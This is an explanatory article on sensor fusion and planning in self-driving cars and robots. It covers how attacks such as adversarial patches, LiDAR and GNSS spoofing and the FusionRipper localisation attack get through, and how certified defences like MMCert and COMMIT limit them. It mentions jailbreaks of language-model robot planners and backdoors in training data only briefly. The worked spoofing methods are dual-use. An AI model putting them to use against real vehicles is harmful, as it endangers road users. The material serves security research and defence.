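# How robots and self-driving vehicles fail under attack: sensor fusion and planning

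## How a machine combines sensors, plans and moves

Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms are embodied systems, which sense the physical world, decide what to do and move in it. Many use several kinds of sensor because each kind works badly in some conditions. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate of nearby objects and the machine's own position. A planner then chooses the next action and a path for it, and a controller turns the path into motion. An error can enter at any stage, accidentally or deliberately, and may fade before it affects the machine's motion or may cause a collision.

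*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes a modular layout shared by cars, ground robots and drones: perception, localisation (working out where the machine is), prediction, planning and control. Drones and ground robots mostly head for a known goal and avoid obstacles along the way. A drone's innermost control loop may run 400 times a second to keep it stable. Cars need to know their position to within a lane, track other road users and predict where they will go next.

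A car is the best example because cars have the fullest version of the chain from sensors to movement. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h down a street with one lane each way. A delivery van has stopped 80 metres ahead, with two wheels on the pavement and the rest of the van in the lane. The car should slow down and steer round the van if there is room, or else stop behind it.

### What each sensor measures

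The camera records a flat image. A neural network finds the van in it and returns a box, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on road-vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), notes that cameras capture rich detail at low cost but perform poorly in low light. A single image also does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Because a neural network interprets the image, an attacker can print an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to make the network err.

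LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and returns a cloud of 3D points. The back of the van shows up as a cluster of points at a known range. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade the measurement, and a distant object returns few points. Because LiDAR depends on light arriving from outside, it is also open to spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that it records as a real measurement. For LiDAR, the false signal is a laser pulse timed to look like an echo.

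Radar sends out radio signals whose frequency sweeps up or down. Mixing the outgoing signal with the returning one gives a difference frequency, from which the processor works out range and speed. Rain and fog affect radar much less than they affect the other two sensors, but its angular resolution is coarse, so the van may blur into whatever stands beside it. If the van is stopped, the speed reading does little to distinguish it from lamp posts and the kerb, because they all approach the car at roughly the car's own speed. Forged radio signals can spoof radar too.

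Satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) and inertial sensors track the car itself, not the van. A GNSS receiver gives an absolute position, but buildings block and reflect the faint satellite signals, and a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which the car can use to keep estimating its position when it loses the satellite signals, but small errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues also describe how sound or electromagnetic waves can make an inertial sensor register motion that never happened.

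### Where the readings meet

Fusion can happen early or late in the processing, and what the software merges differs accordingly.

Early fusion merges raw or barely processed data. A calibration matrix, which encodes the relative position and orientation of the LiDAR and the camera, projects each LiDAR point onto the image, so that a point on the van's rear door has both a distance and a colour. Khan and colleagues write the joint input as F = [φ_img(I); φ_pc(T·PC)], where I is the image, PC is the point cloud and T is the calibration matrix. Each φ extracts features from one sensor, and the semicolon puts the two results side by side. Early fusion gives the model a lot to learn from, but it takes a lot of computation and depends heavily on an accurate T. If the camera slips by one degree on its mount, a point 50 metres away lands almost 0.9 metres off, so a LiDAR point near the edge of a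 van can be matched to a part of the image that shows open road.

In mid-level fusion, a separate network processes each sensor's data, and the software then merges the learned features, often on a shared grid that shows the scene from above. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most recent camera-radar models use this arrangement. The model learns during training how much weight to give each sensor in each situation. Engineers have no explicit rule to look up, so it is hard to predict what the model will do when one sensor is wrong.

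Late fusion combines detections that have already been made from each sensor's data. The camera's detector draws one box around the van and the LiDAR's detector draws another, and the software must decide whether both boxes belong to the same object. A common test projects the LiDAR box into the image and divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the software counts the boxes as one van. A high threshold can make it count one van as two, while a low threshold can make it merge the van with the courier standing next to it. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists tolerance of missing data as the strength of this kind of fusion and inconsistent decisions as its weakness. The software also needs a rule for when the camera detects a van and the LiDAR detects nothing.

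The labels for types of fusion are imprecise, so it is safer to check what the software merges than to rely on what its designers call it. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) places PointPainting, a method that attaches the camera's per-pixel class scores to LiDAR points, between early and mid-level fusion. The camera-radar study uses "late fusion" for a model that joins features after separate encoders, which others would call mid-level.

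Fusion also happens over time. *Perception component design*, from the documentation for the open-source driving stack Autoware, describes a tracker that accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each stream, engineers set which outputs the tracker may rely on (an object's existence, size, class or orientation) and whether the stream may start a new track. A stream without that permission can only support existing tracks.

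A separate fusion process estimates the car's own position, usually from GNSS, inertial sensors and a comparison of LiDAR or camera data with a map. A Kalman filter often combines these inputs, weighing each new measurement against a running prediction. The sensors measure the van's position relative to the car, but the lane's position comes from the map, so the software needs the car's position on the map to work out how far the van sticks into the lane. If the estimate of the car's position is half a metre out, the van's calculated position will be half a metre out too.

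### From a list of objects to a turn of the wheel

Tracking identifies the van as the same object from one frame to the next and estimates its speed. It also fills short gaps in detection. In Autoware, for example, a component uses existing tracks to keep an object that the detectors briefly miss, so a van that goes undetected for one frame normally remains tracked. This can also harm the car, because the system can keep a false object in the same way once it has lasted long enough to be tracked.

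Prediction then estimates where each tracked object will go, based on the shape of the road and the traffic around it. The result is commonly several possible paths with probabilities. The best forecast for the van is that it stays put. Baidu's Apollo, another open-source stack, may skip prediction for an object that moves too slowly, according to Zhang and colleagues. The forecast matters far more for a cyclist or an oncoming car, and a small error in measured position can become a large error in the position predicted a few seconds ahead.

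Planning usually has three levels. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) calls them path planning (the route to the destination), behaviour planning (change lane, overtake, merge) and motion planning (the exact trajectory). Other papers use "path" for a shorter stretch of the route. In *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), the behaviour selector picks one of several candidate paths and a target position on it about five seconds ahead. At 50 km/h that is roughly 70 metres, so the van will be close enough to affect this choice within a second.

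In a 2024 version of Autoware's *behavior path avoidance module*, the car steers round an object such as the van only if the object is close to the lane, has stopped, belongs to a permitted class and is not in the centre of the route. The last condition keeps the car from overtaking a queue at a red light. Perception therefore has to get the van's type, speed and sideways position right. If an error shifts the van's perceived position towards the middle of the lane, the car could wait behind it indefinitely. A timer helps prevent the module from switching rapidly between treating an object as moving and as stopped. Without a safeguard like this, a small change in input can produce a large or flickering change in the chosen action, a fault known as planning instability.

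The example settings in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* require at least 0.7 metres of clearance from a parked vehicle. If the lane is too narrow for that, Autoware's *planning tuning* guide describes a path that moves into the opposite lane if the operator allows it, and a stop behind the obstacle otherwise. Autoware's obstacle stop module calculates how hard the car would have to brake and cancels the planned stop if the result exceeds a set limit, because the module is not meant for emergency braking. Emergency stops can use cruder data, the positions of obstacle points alone, so the car may still brake for a van that the object detector missed.

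The planner produces a trajectory. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second and gives position, speed and acceleration at each step. A validator, independent of the modules that made the trajectory, checks it for collisions and other faults before it reaches the controller. The controller converts it into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects the car when it strays from the planned path. The cycle repeats as the car moves and its sensors take new readings.

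### Designs with fewer joints

Engineers like the modular chain because they can inspect each connection between modules and write safety rules into it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the AI components of driving systems, that industry-grade vehicles mostly used the modular chain and that end-to-end models were used for demonstrations. That has since changed. Autoware still uses a modular stack by default, but its current version also offers a learned planner. Its *autonomous driving stack architecture* sets out a move towards end-to-end learning, citing the trouble hand-written stacks have with unfamiliar scenes and with negotiated manoeuvres such as merging and giving way.

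A vision-language-action model, or VLA, goes furthest, using a single learned model to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. If an arm is told to put a cup on a shelf, the model produces a stream of small motions without first producing a list of objects or a written plan. The nearest equivalent in driving is EMMA, a Waymo research model that Vanhoucke presents in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. It takes images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. A model of this kind would respond to the van by outputting waypoints that bend round it. If the waypoints did not bend, an investigator could not point to a missing box around the van as the cause, because the model does not output boxes.

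Other robots use a language model to plan and conventional or separately trained skills to move. Given the instruction "clear the table", the model writes steps: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink. Each step calls a skill with its own sensing and control. People can read the plan and software can check it before anything moves, which a VLA does not offer. But a readable step can still be wrong, or dangerous in a particular kitchen. Attackers can also target the planner through text. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to set aside its safety rules, among the threats to planning.

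Deployed systems may mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is technically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts the behavior of other road users and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories. This is Waymo's own account, and it gives little detail on how the verification works. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave speed as a reason for the fusion encoder, because milliseconds count when something appears from behind a parked car.

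### Attacks, faults and harm

An attacker can have several goals. Object removal makes the system fail to report the stopped van, so the car may drive into it. With a ghost object, the system reports a van on an empty road, and the car brakes or swerves for nothing. A wrong position attack shifts the car's estimate of where it is, so the car leaves its lane. A wrong action attack changes what the system chooses to do, with little or no effect on perception, as when a robot arm picks up the knife instead of the spoon. The attacker may also want to keep the vehicle from moving. Shen and colleagues describe a vehicle stuck for a long time in front of an obstacle that does not exist, or at a traffic light it wrongly detects as red, with traffic backing up behind it.

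Attackers have three broad kinds of access. They can alter the scene, for example with a sticker or an odd-shaped or carefully placed object. They can aim a signal at a sensor. Or they can get into the software or the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a trained model misbehave. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can optimise against them. In a black-box attack, they don't, but they may develop the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, and might see the model's confidence scores but not its weights. White-box results give a good idea of the worst case, but they don't reliably indicate what a stranger at the roadside could do.

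Perception can fail without an attacker, for example when low sun blinds the camera, a calibration drifts, a LiDAR frame arrives late, or the van carries a load unlike any in the detector's training data. An attack can give the planner the same faulty object list, so many of the consequences are the same. The likelihood differs, because faults occur at whatever rate conditions produce them, while an attacker chooses the place and moment and can search for the most harmful input. Redundancy helps against independent faults, but less when one cause, such as dense fog or a deliberate attack on two sensors, disturbs several sensors at once.

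The most important distinction when weighing the evidence is between component-level results, which show an error in one module alone, and system-level results, which show a change in what the whole machine physically does. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm". If the LiDAR detector misses the van in one frame at 80 metres, the camera may still report it, the tracker fills in the missed frame and nobody in the car notices. If every sensor misses the van for the last two seconds, the car probably hits it. The outcome therefore depends largely on how long an error lasts, how close to the car it appears and whether it persists after fusion. System-level evidence requires testing the full stack on a real or simulated vehicle in a closed loop, where the machine's actions change what it senses next.

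The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker meets a stated goal, which may be modest. For example, a patch might hide the van in 90 per cent of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in ten consecutive frames would be about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Real frames are not independent, so the true chance could be well above or below that, and hiding the van in 90 per cent of frames does not mean a 90 per cent crash rate. Robot studies often report the task success rate instead, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. A fall in that rate shows that the robot failed more often, but not that it did what the attacker wanted or that anyone was in danger.

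Each kind of evidence can settle a different part of the matter.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis | Under which assumptions does a fused estimate stay within bounds when a sensor is wrong? |
| Experiments on recorded data | Does a given change in the sensor data make a detector or fusion model err? |
| Physical tests on sensors and vehicles | Can someone produce that change with real objects or signals, against real hardware? |
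| Closed-loop tests of planners | Does the error alter the driving once the vehicle reacts and the scene changes with it? |
| Trials on robot arms | Does an attack that works in simulation also spoil the task on a physical arm? |
| Tests of language-model planners | Does the model write unsafe steps into a plan, and does anything stop the robot from carrying them out? |
| Records from deployed machines | Which failures have happened in service, and what caused them? |

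## Why fusion can fail: analysis and formal guarantees

A car with both a camera and a LiDAR seems safer than a car with only one of them, because both sensors would have to miss the stopped van for the car to miss it. If each sensor misses the van in 1 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.01 per cent of frames (0.01 × 0.01), a hundredth of the rate for one sensor.

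Multiplying the two rates is only valid if the errors are independent. Suppose half of each sensor's misses happen in thick fog, which blinds both at once. Both sensors then miss the van in at least 0.5 per cent of frames, so adding the second sensor has only about halved the miss rate. A deliberate attack on both sensors can make their errors even more dependent than fog does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMMIT* that the intuition that fusion is more robust depends on nobody attacking several kinds of sensor at once, and researchers have already built attacks that do. Zhang and colleagues cite one that uses a physical object shaped so that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detects it.

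### Voting with two sensors and with three

An attacker who controls only one sensor can still succeed, depending on how the software resolves conflicting detections. For example, an attacker might fully control the LiDAR data in a late-fusion system with one camera and one LiDAR. If the software reports an object whenever either sensor detects it, the attacker can add a ghost object but cannot hide a van that the camera detects. If the software requires both sensors to detect an object, the attacker can no longer add a ghost using LiDAR data alone, but can hide a real van by deleting it from that data.

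If the software has only two sensors to rely on and an attacker could have compromised either one, no fusion rule can always give the right answer. Suppose there is a van in the street, and the camera detects it but the attacker has erased it from the LiDAR data. Now suppose the same street is empty, and the LiDAR correctly detects nothing but the attacker has added a fake van to the camera data. The software receives the same readings in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. This also applies to a neural network that fuses the data, however well trained, as long as the forged data look genuine.

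To do better, the software needs extra information, such as where the van was a moment ago or whether laser pulses pass through a supposedly solid object. Zhang and colleagues list defences that test LiDAR data for consistency over time and plausible occlusion.

A third sensor also helps. If the software accepts whatever two of the three report, an attacker who controls one sensor can neither add nor remove an object, provided the other two are right. If three uncompromised sensors each independently miss the van in 1 per cent of frames, two-of-three voting misses it in about 0.03 per cent. If an attacker stops one from reporting the van, the other two must both detect it, and the vote fails in about 2 per cent of frames, twice the miss rate of a single uncompromised sensor. A majority vote needs five sensors to withstand two compromised ones.

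The third sensor also has to detect obstacles reliably. Radar is the obvious candidate, but it struggles to tell a stopped van from lamp posts and the kerb. More cameras may not help either, since the same adversarial patch could fool all of them.

### How a false position enters the estimate

Software that estimates the car's own position cannot simply vote, because its inputs are numbers that never agree exactly. A Kalman filter takes a weighted average instead. Consider only the car's sideways position on the road. The filter holds an estimate x with variance P, which expresses how unsure the estimate is, and receives a measurement z with variance R. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

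new estimate = x + K(z − x)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the errors in x and z are independent, the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P + K²R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the gain that makes this variance smallest:

K = P / (P + R)

An uncertain estimate therefore moves a long way towards a precise measurement, and a confident estimate hardly moves towards a vague one.

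Suppose the estimate is exactly right and a spoofed GNSS receiver reports a position 2 metres too far to the right. With P = 1 and R = 0.01 (both in square metres), K is 0.990 and the estimate moves 1.98 metres. With P = 0.01 and R = 1, K is 0.0099 and the same false signal moves the estimate about 2 centimetres, a hundredth as far.

Filters usually have an outlier gate to keep out wild measurements. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes the common version, a chi-squared test. It divides the squared disagreement by the combined variance, (z − x)² / (P + R), and treats the measurement as an outlier if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. If the filter's variances are accurate, about 5 per cent of genuine measurements also exceed the threshold. The 2-metre offset gives 4/1.01 = 3.96, so the gate just rejects it. An offset of 1.96 metres passes and moves the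 uncertain estimate by 1.94 metres. The test gives the same results for the confident estimate, because P + R is also 1.01.

A bigger weakness is that the gate compares each measurement with the filter's estimate, because the true position is unknown. Suppose spoofed positions have dragged the estimate half a metre to the right, while matching LiDAR scans to a map still gives the true position. If P and the LiDAR's R are both 0.01, the LiDAR position scores 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, and the filter discards it. A spoofed GNSS position 10 centimetres to the right of the estimate, with the same variance, scores only 0.5 and passes. With these values, the filter rejects the correct LiDAR position once the estimate is more than 28 centimetres off.

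Accepting false measurements also lowers the filter's estimate of its own error. Each update reduces the variance from P to (1 − K)P whatever the measured value, so the variance shrinks just as fast when the measurements are false.

LiDAR positions can pull the estimate back before it has drifted that far. If the car's motion adds no uncertainty and the gate accepts the LiDAR positions, n LiDAR updates leave a fraction R/(R + nP) of the original error. With P = 0.01, five updates leave one sixth of the error if the LiDAR's R is 0.01, but two thirds if R is 0.1. A spoofed offset that would normally fade can therefore build up while the LiDAR matching is uncertain.

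### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues found this in real software and called it the take-over effect. They studied the localisation module of Baidu's Apollo, which fuses GNSS, inertial sensors and LiDAR map matching, and which had a reported accuracy of 5.4 centimetres. Baidu had released the module only as compiled code, so they treated it as a black box. The module was a reasonable target because 14 of the 18 papers on fused localisation that they found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used some form of Kalman filter.

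They first measured how far the best possible spoofing could push the position estimate. For ten-second windows of a four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California, they searched exhaustively for the false positions that caused the largest sideways error. In 76 per cent of the windows, that error was less than the 0.895 metres needed to take a car off a local road. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres. Fusion mostly limited the effect of spoofing, as its designers had hoped. But in 14 per cent of the real windows the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially, and they found in the logs that the filter had rejected the LiDAR positions as outliers.

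These windows tended to start with an uncertain estimate and contain LiDAR positions with high reported uncertainty, which fits the algebra. The correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44) and came from a single drive.

An attacker on the road cannot see how uncertain the filter is. In FusionRipper, an attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker therefore follows the target car, spoofs a small constant offset and watches how the car moves. If the car drifts to the edge of its lane, the filter is probably in a weak period, and the attacker makes each new offset larger than the last. The car drifts opposite to the false offset because its controller steers the estimated position back to the lane centre.

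The researchers tested the attack on six recordings: the Apollo drive and five drives from KAIST Complex Urban, a public dataset. The KAIST drives came without the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so they assumed that the matching always returned the true position. They also picked the local drives on which the filter was most confident. Both choices made the attack harder.

| Test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
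|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings chosen in advance on other recordings, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Constant offset only, Apollo drive | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset from the start, Apollo drive | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets, Apollo drive | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The abstract's success rates of 97 and 91.3 per cent depend on picking the best settings for each recording after the fact and allowing up to two minutes for each attack. The second row is closer to what an attacker could expect, though it still assumes trial runs on the same model of car. An attack counts as a success if it moves the fused estimate by the required distance, whether or not the car would crash, and the rates cover every possible starting moment in the recording.

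Shen and colleagues also tested the attack after adding the effects of Apollo's own steering to the recorded data. It succeeded in 97.0 per cent of cases when the goal was to make the car leave the road and 93.9 per cent when the goal was to move it into the oncoming lane, almost as often as before. They then ran the complete Apollo stack in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. These runs provide system-level evidence, but only from two simulated scenarios.

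They did not attack a real vehicle, citing cost and the legal restrictions on GNSS spoofing, so how precisely an attacker can spoof a moving car remains a key open question. Their main test of robustness assumed that the spoofed position would typically be within about 6 centimetres of the intended one. With three times that error, the attack's success rate on the Apollo drive fell to 84.3 per cent for making the car leave the road and 74.2 per cent for moving it into the oncoming lane. Zhang and colleagues put the precision of real GNSS spoofing at around a metre in many cases, a far larger error than the test covered. They also consider the need to spoof without interruption the main obstacle to this attack.

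The evidence beyond Apollo is limited. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other Kalman filters, but their position estimates were already off by more than a metre without any attack, and random offsets pushed the vehicle off the road in over 95 per cent of cases. Shen and colleagues could not say whether Waymo's or General Motors' vehicles were vulnerable, because neither company had published its localisation software.

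As a short-term defence, they suggested checking the estimate against lane markings detected by the camera, which the latest Apollo release at the time did not do. An alarm would still leave the car without a reliable position, perhaps in the middle of a motorway. Shen and three co-authors returned to lane detection as a defence in a 2023 paper. Zhang and colleagues group FusionRipper with *The Ghost Navigator*, a 2025 attack paper on localisation in self-driving cars. They say that, for the whole group, the GNSS error reaches the final position only if GNSS dominates the fusion.

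### Tracing an error to the brakes

That condition is one of many in the System Error Propagation Graph, a method Zhang and colleagues devised to compare attacks from 121 papers. Each node is an attack, a component error or a physical consequence such as a collision. Links between nodes are labeled with conditions that must hold for the error to pass. Nodes are also rated on properties including precision (how exactly the attacker controls the error), continuity (how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame) and distance from the vehicle.

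Rules keep the ratings consistent. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high by filling in missed frames. An error gets through fusion only if it dominates the other sensors' data. Braking or a collision requires an error close to the vehicle. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences.

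Their worked example is a LiDAR spoofing attack meant to make a car brake hard for a ghost vehicle. In the direct version of the attack, the LiDAR detector reports the ghost, the planner finds an obstacle just ahead, and the car brakes. This requires the ghost to appear very close to the car, and spoofing a modern LiDAR at under 5 metres is difficult.

The other route is through tracking and prediction. The attacker creates a moving ghost at medium range and sustains it over many frames so that the tracker picks it up. The prediction module then extends the ghost's path until it conflicts with the car's, and the planner brakes for a collision predicted a few seconds ahead. Zhang and colleagues consider this route more feasible because existing techniques can sustain a moving ghost at that range.

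They based this judgement on published results and did not test the two routes against each other on a vehicle. Their own description of Apollo gives a reason for caution. Apollo uses its neural predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on lane information. A moving ghost at medium range may therefore affect Apollo differently from a research pipeline that sends every object to a neural predictor.

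Both routes also require the false LiDAR detection to survive fusion with the camera, which few researchers have tested. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only 4 had been evaluated under sensor fusion. An attack on a single sensor can still defeat fusion. The frustum attack, for example, places false LiDAR points where they are consistent with the camera image.

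Li and colleagues reached a similar view of the research in a broader review of over 500 papers on embodied AI. They list the fragility of multimodal fusion and the instability of planning under jailbreak attacks among the challenges that the field has overlooked. Planning can also become unstable without a jailbreak, for example because of a small error in an object's position. We can infer little from researchers' lack of attention to these problems about how often machines fail in these ways. Li and colleagues also describe weaknesses in perception as cascading into planning and action, but the propagation graphs suggest that this depends on conditions, since many errors stop at fusion or tracking.

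One such condition is how long the error lasts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. The effect also depends on the type of error. Misreading a stop sign has an obvious consequence, but a late detection causes a collision only at certain relative speeds. Errors in the car's estimated position can affect detection, prediction and planning, which all rely on it.

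Zhang and colleagues also used the graphs to look for unstudied attacks, and tried three on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. In the first, they delayed the LiDAR data by a second, and the fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Every LiDAR point was genuine but arrived too late to match the camera image, a kind of failure that voting on true and false readings does not capture. In the second, switching a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker drop the car and its history. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position led the predictor to forecast that another car would accelerate towards it. The researchers present these as proofs of concept, and say that judging feasibility would take real-world tests.

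The graphs show which routes are open under which conditions, but they do not give the probability of any route. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers that they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how they handle uncertainty. The method assumes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so it leaves out end-to-end driving models and systems built on foundation models, and is of little use for analysing a VLA.

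### What a certificate covers

Most defences have been tested only against known attacks, so a new attack may break them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, so its value depends on those limits.

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first certified defence for multimodal models. They assume a white-box attacker who can alter, add or delete a limited number of elements in each modality, such as pixels in a camera image and in a LiDAR depth image, and can change each of those pixels by any amount.

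The defence runs the model many times, each time on a small random sample of the elements (such as pixels) from each modality, and takes the most common answer. If the attacker has altered only a few elements, many samples contain none of them. If a modality has n elements, the attacker has altered r of them and the defence samples k, the chance that the sample contains no altered elements is C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Multiplying these chances across the modalities gives ρ, the chance that the whole sample contains no altered elements.

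The attacker can influence the model's answers only on the remaining share of samples, 1 − ρ. At worst, the leading answer loses that whole share and the runner-up gains it. So if p_A is the share of samples that give the leading answer and p_B the share that give the runner-up, the result cannot change as long as

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

This is the theorem for altered elements, apart from small rounding terms. The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates bounds for them from a finite number of runs, and the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

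If two images have 10,000 pixels each, and an attacker alters 10 pixels in each, then sampling 100 pixels from each gives a ρ of about 0.82. The leading answer then needs a margin of about 36 percentage points, so a 70–30 split is safe but 65–35 is not. With 50 altered pixels in each image, ρ drops to about 0.37, and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

Smaller samples would tolerate more altered pixels but give the model less information. If a sticker covers a square of 40 by 40 pixels in a camera image of two million, each sample must contain fewer than 900 pixels to keep ρ above one half. If the attacker controls all the data from one sensor, as in the voting example, no sample is clean and the guarantee no longer holds.

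A certified prediction can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues call a prediction certifiably stable if no permitted attack can change it, and certifiably robust only if it is also correct. They tested the method on recognising emotions from video and sound, and on road segmentation, in which a model labels the road pixels in an image. They report that it clearly outperformed a certified defence extended from single-modality models. Only road segmentation is relevant to driving, and that test involved no vehicle detection, tracking or planning, so it cannot show whether a car would stop for the van.

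COMMIT, a method from Huang and colleagues, certifies that a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data will keep detecting the vehicle ahead when that vehicle turns or changes distance within set limits. It adds random noise to both inputs, with a different amount for each sensor, and uses the median of the detector's outputs. It then tests a grid of angles or distances and uses a mathematical bound to cover the values in between.

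That bound works by replacing the median at each grid point with a lower percentile. Let D be the largest change in the sensor data between any permitted position and its nearest grid point, measured relative to the added noise and combined over both sensors. The lower percentile is Φ(−D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 0.5, this is the 31st percentile. If this percentile of the detector's confidence is at least 0.8 (the usual threshold) at every grid point, the median confidence is at least 0.8 at every position in between. A finer grid makes D smaller and the bound tighter, but takes more computation.

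The proof assumes that between two neighbouring grid points the sensor data never change by more than they do at the end points. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it. In the driving simulator CARLA, they reached up to 100 per cent certified detection accuracy when the vehicle ahead rotated. They also found that fusion models could have stronger guarantees than single-sensor models, although they report the largest gain as 48.39 per cent in their abstract and 53.23 per cent in their introduction.

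The COMMIT results support fusion for disturbances that affect both sensors consistently. When the vehicle ahead turns, the camera and LiDAR data still agree because both sensors record the same real change. COMMIT's guarantee for turning and shifting vehicles does not cover spoofing of one sensor, which makes the data disagree. Zhang and colleagues' review of work up to 2025 cites only two certified fusion methods, MMCert (2024) and COMMIT (2025).

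## Experiments on recorded driving data

The guarantees in MMCert and COMMIT cover only small or well-defined changes to the sensor data. To learn what happens beyond those limits, researchers mostly run fusion models on recorded drives. They run the detector on a public recording, alter the data from one or more sensors and run the detector again. People have marked the real cars, pedestrians and cyclists in these recordings with boxes, so researchers can measure how much worse the detector performs on the altered data.

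Most of the experiments below use one of two datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, has a forward-facing camera and a LiDAR that makes about ten scans a second. nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has six cameras that together cover every direction, five radars, and a LiDAR that makes 20 scans a second. Only two moments in each second of nuScenes are labeled.

### Scoring a detector

The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones, especially with high confidence. Suppose a recording contains three real cars and the detector returns four boxes. When the boxes are ranked from most to least confident, the third is wrong and the others each match a different car. At each correct box, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision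 for cars is the mean of these, (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. Averaging over classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists gives the mAP. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate it, and some papers write 0.92 as 92.

If an attack moves the first box too far from its car to count as correct, the list becomes wrong, right, wrong, right. The two cars still found give precisions of 1/2 and 2/4, and the missed car gives zero, so the average precision falls by almost two thirds, to 0.33.

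Benchmarks differ in how far a detected box can be from the true box before it counts as wrong. For cars, KITTI usually requires the two boxes to overlap by 70 per cent, measured as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. If a car is 4.5 metres long and its box is perfect except that it sits 0.8 metres too far back, the overlap is 3.7/5.3, just under 70 per cent, and the box counts as wrong. nuScenes instead measures the distance between the boxes' centres, and averages the results for limits from half a metre to 4 metres. A large fall in mAP can therefore occur while the detector still reports the cars, and a planner would probably still brake for a car reported 0.8 metres out of place.

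### Faults without an attacker

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) collected the published nuScenes scores of five fusion models, along with scores for versions trained on only one sensor. The differences indicate how much each sensor contributes.

| Model | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 |
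| TransFusion | not given | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| DeepInteraction | not given | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 |

The two BEVFusion models, from separate teams, use mid-level fusion on a shared bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. Adding a camera to a LiDAR raises the score by 0.007 to 0.088. The camera-only versions score between a third and just over half as high as the fused versions.

These figures come from models designed for fewer sensors, so they may not show what happens when a car's LiDAR fails on the road. A network trained on both inputs may do worse without one of them than a model that never had it. Cheng and colleagues came closer to a real fault by adding noise to one sensor at a time on a small part of nuScenes, either giving some pixels random values or moving some LiDAR points to random positions. LiDAR noise hurt the fused models considerably more than camera noise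 did. However, real faults are rarely random in this way, because mud on a lens or fog in front of a LiDAR affects whole regions at once.

Misalignment can happen in space, when a calibration slips, or in time, when one sensor's data arrive late. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, cite earlier work in which small accidental delays in one sensor noticeably degraded perception. In their own tests, a camera image one frame late reduced BEVFusion's mAP for cars by 7.4 per cent but barely affected MVXNet, an older model. A late LiDAR scan harmed both models far more. These results also apply to ordinary faults, because the detector receives the same data whether a fault or an attacker caused the delay.

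An attacker would therefore seem to gain most by attacking the LiDAR. But spoofing a LiDAR takes lasers and electronics, while a camera can be attacked with a printed patch. Researchers have tried attacking each sensor alone and both together.

### One object for both sensors

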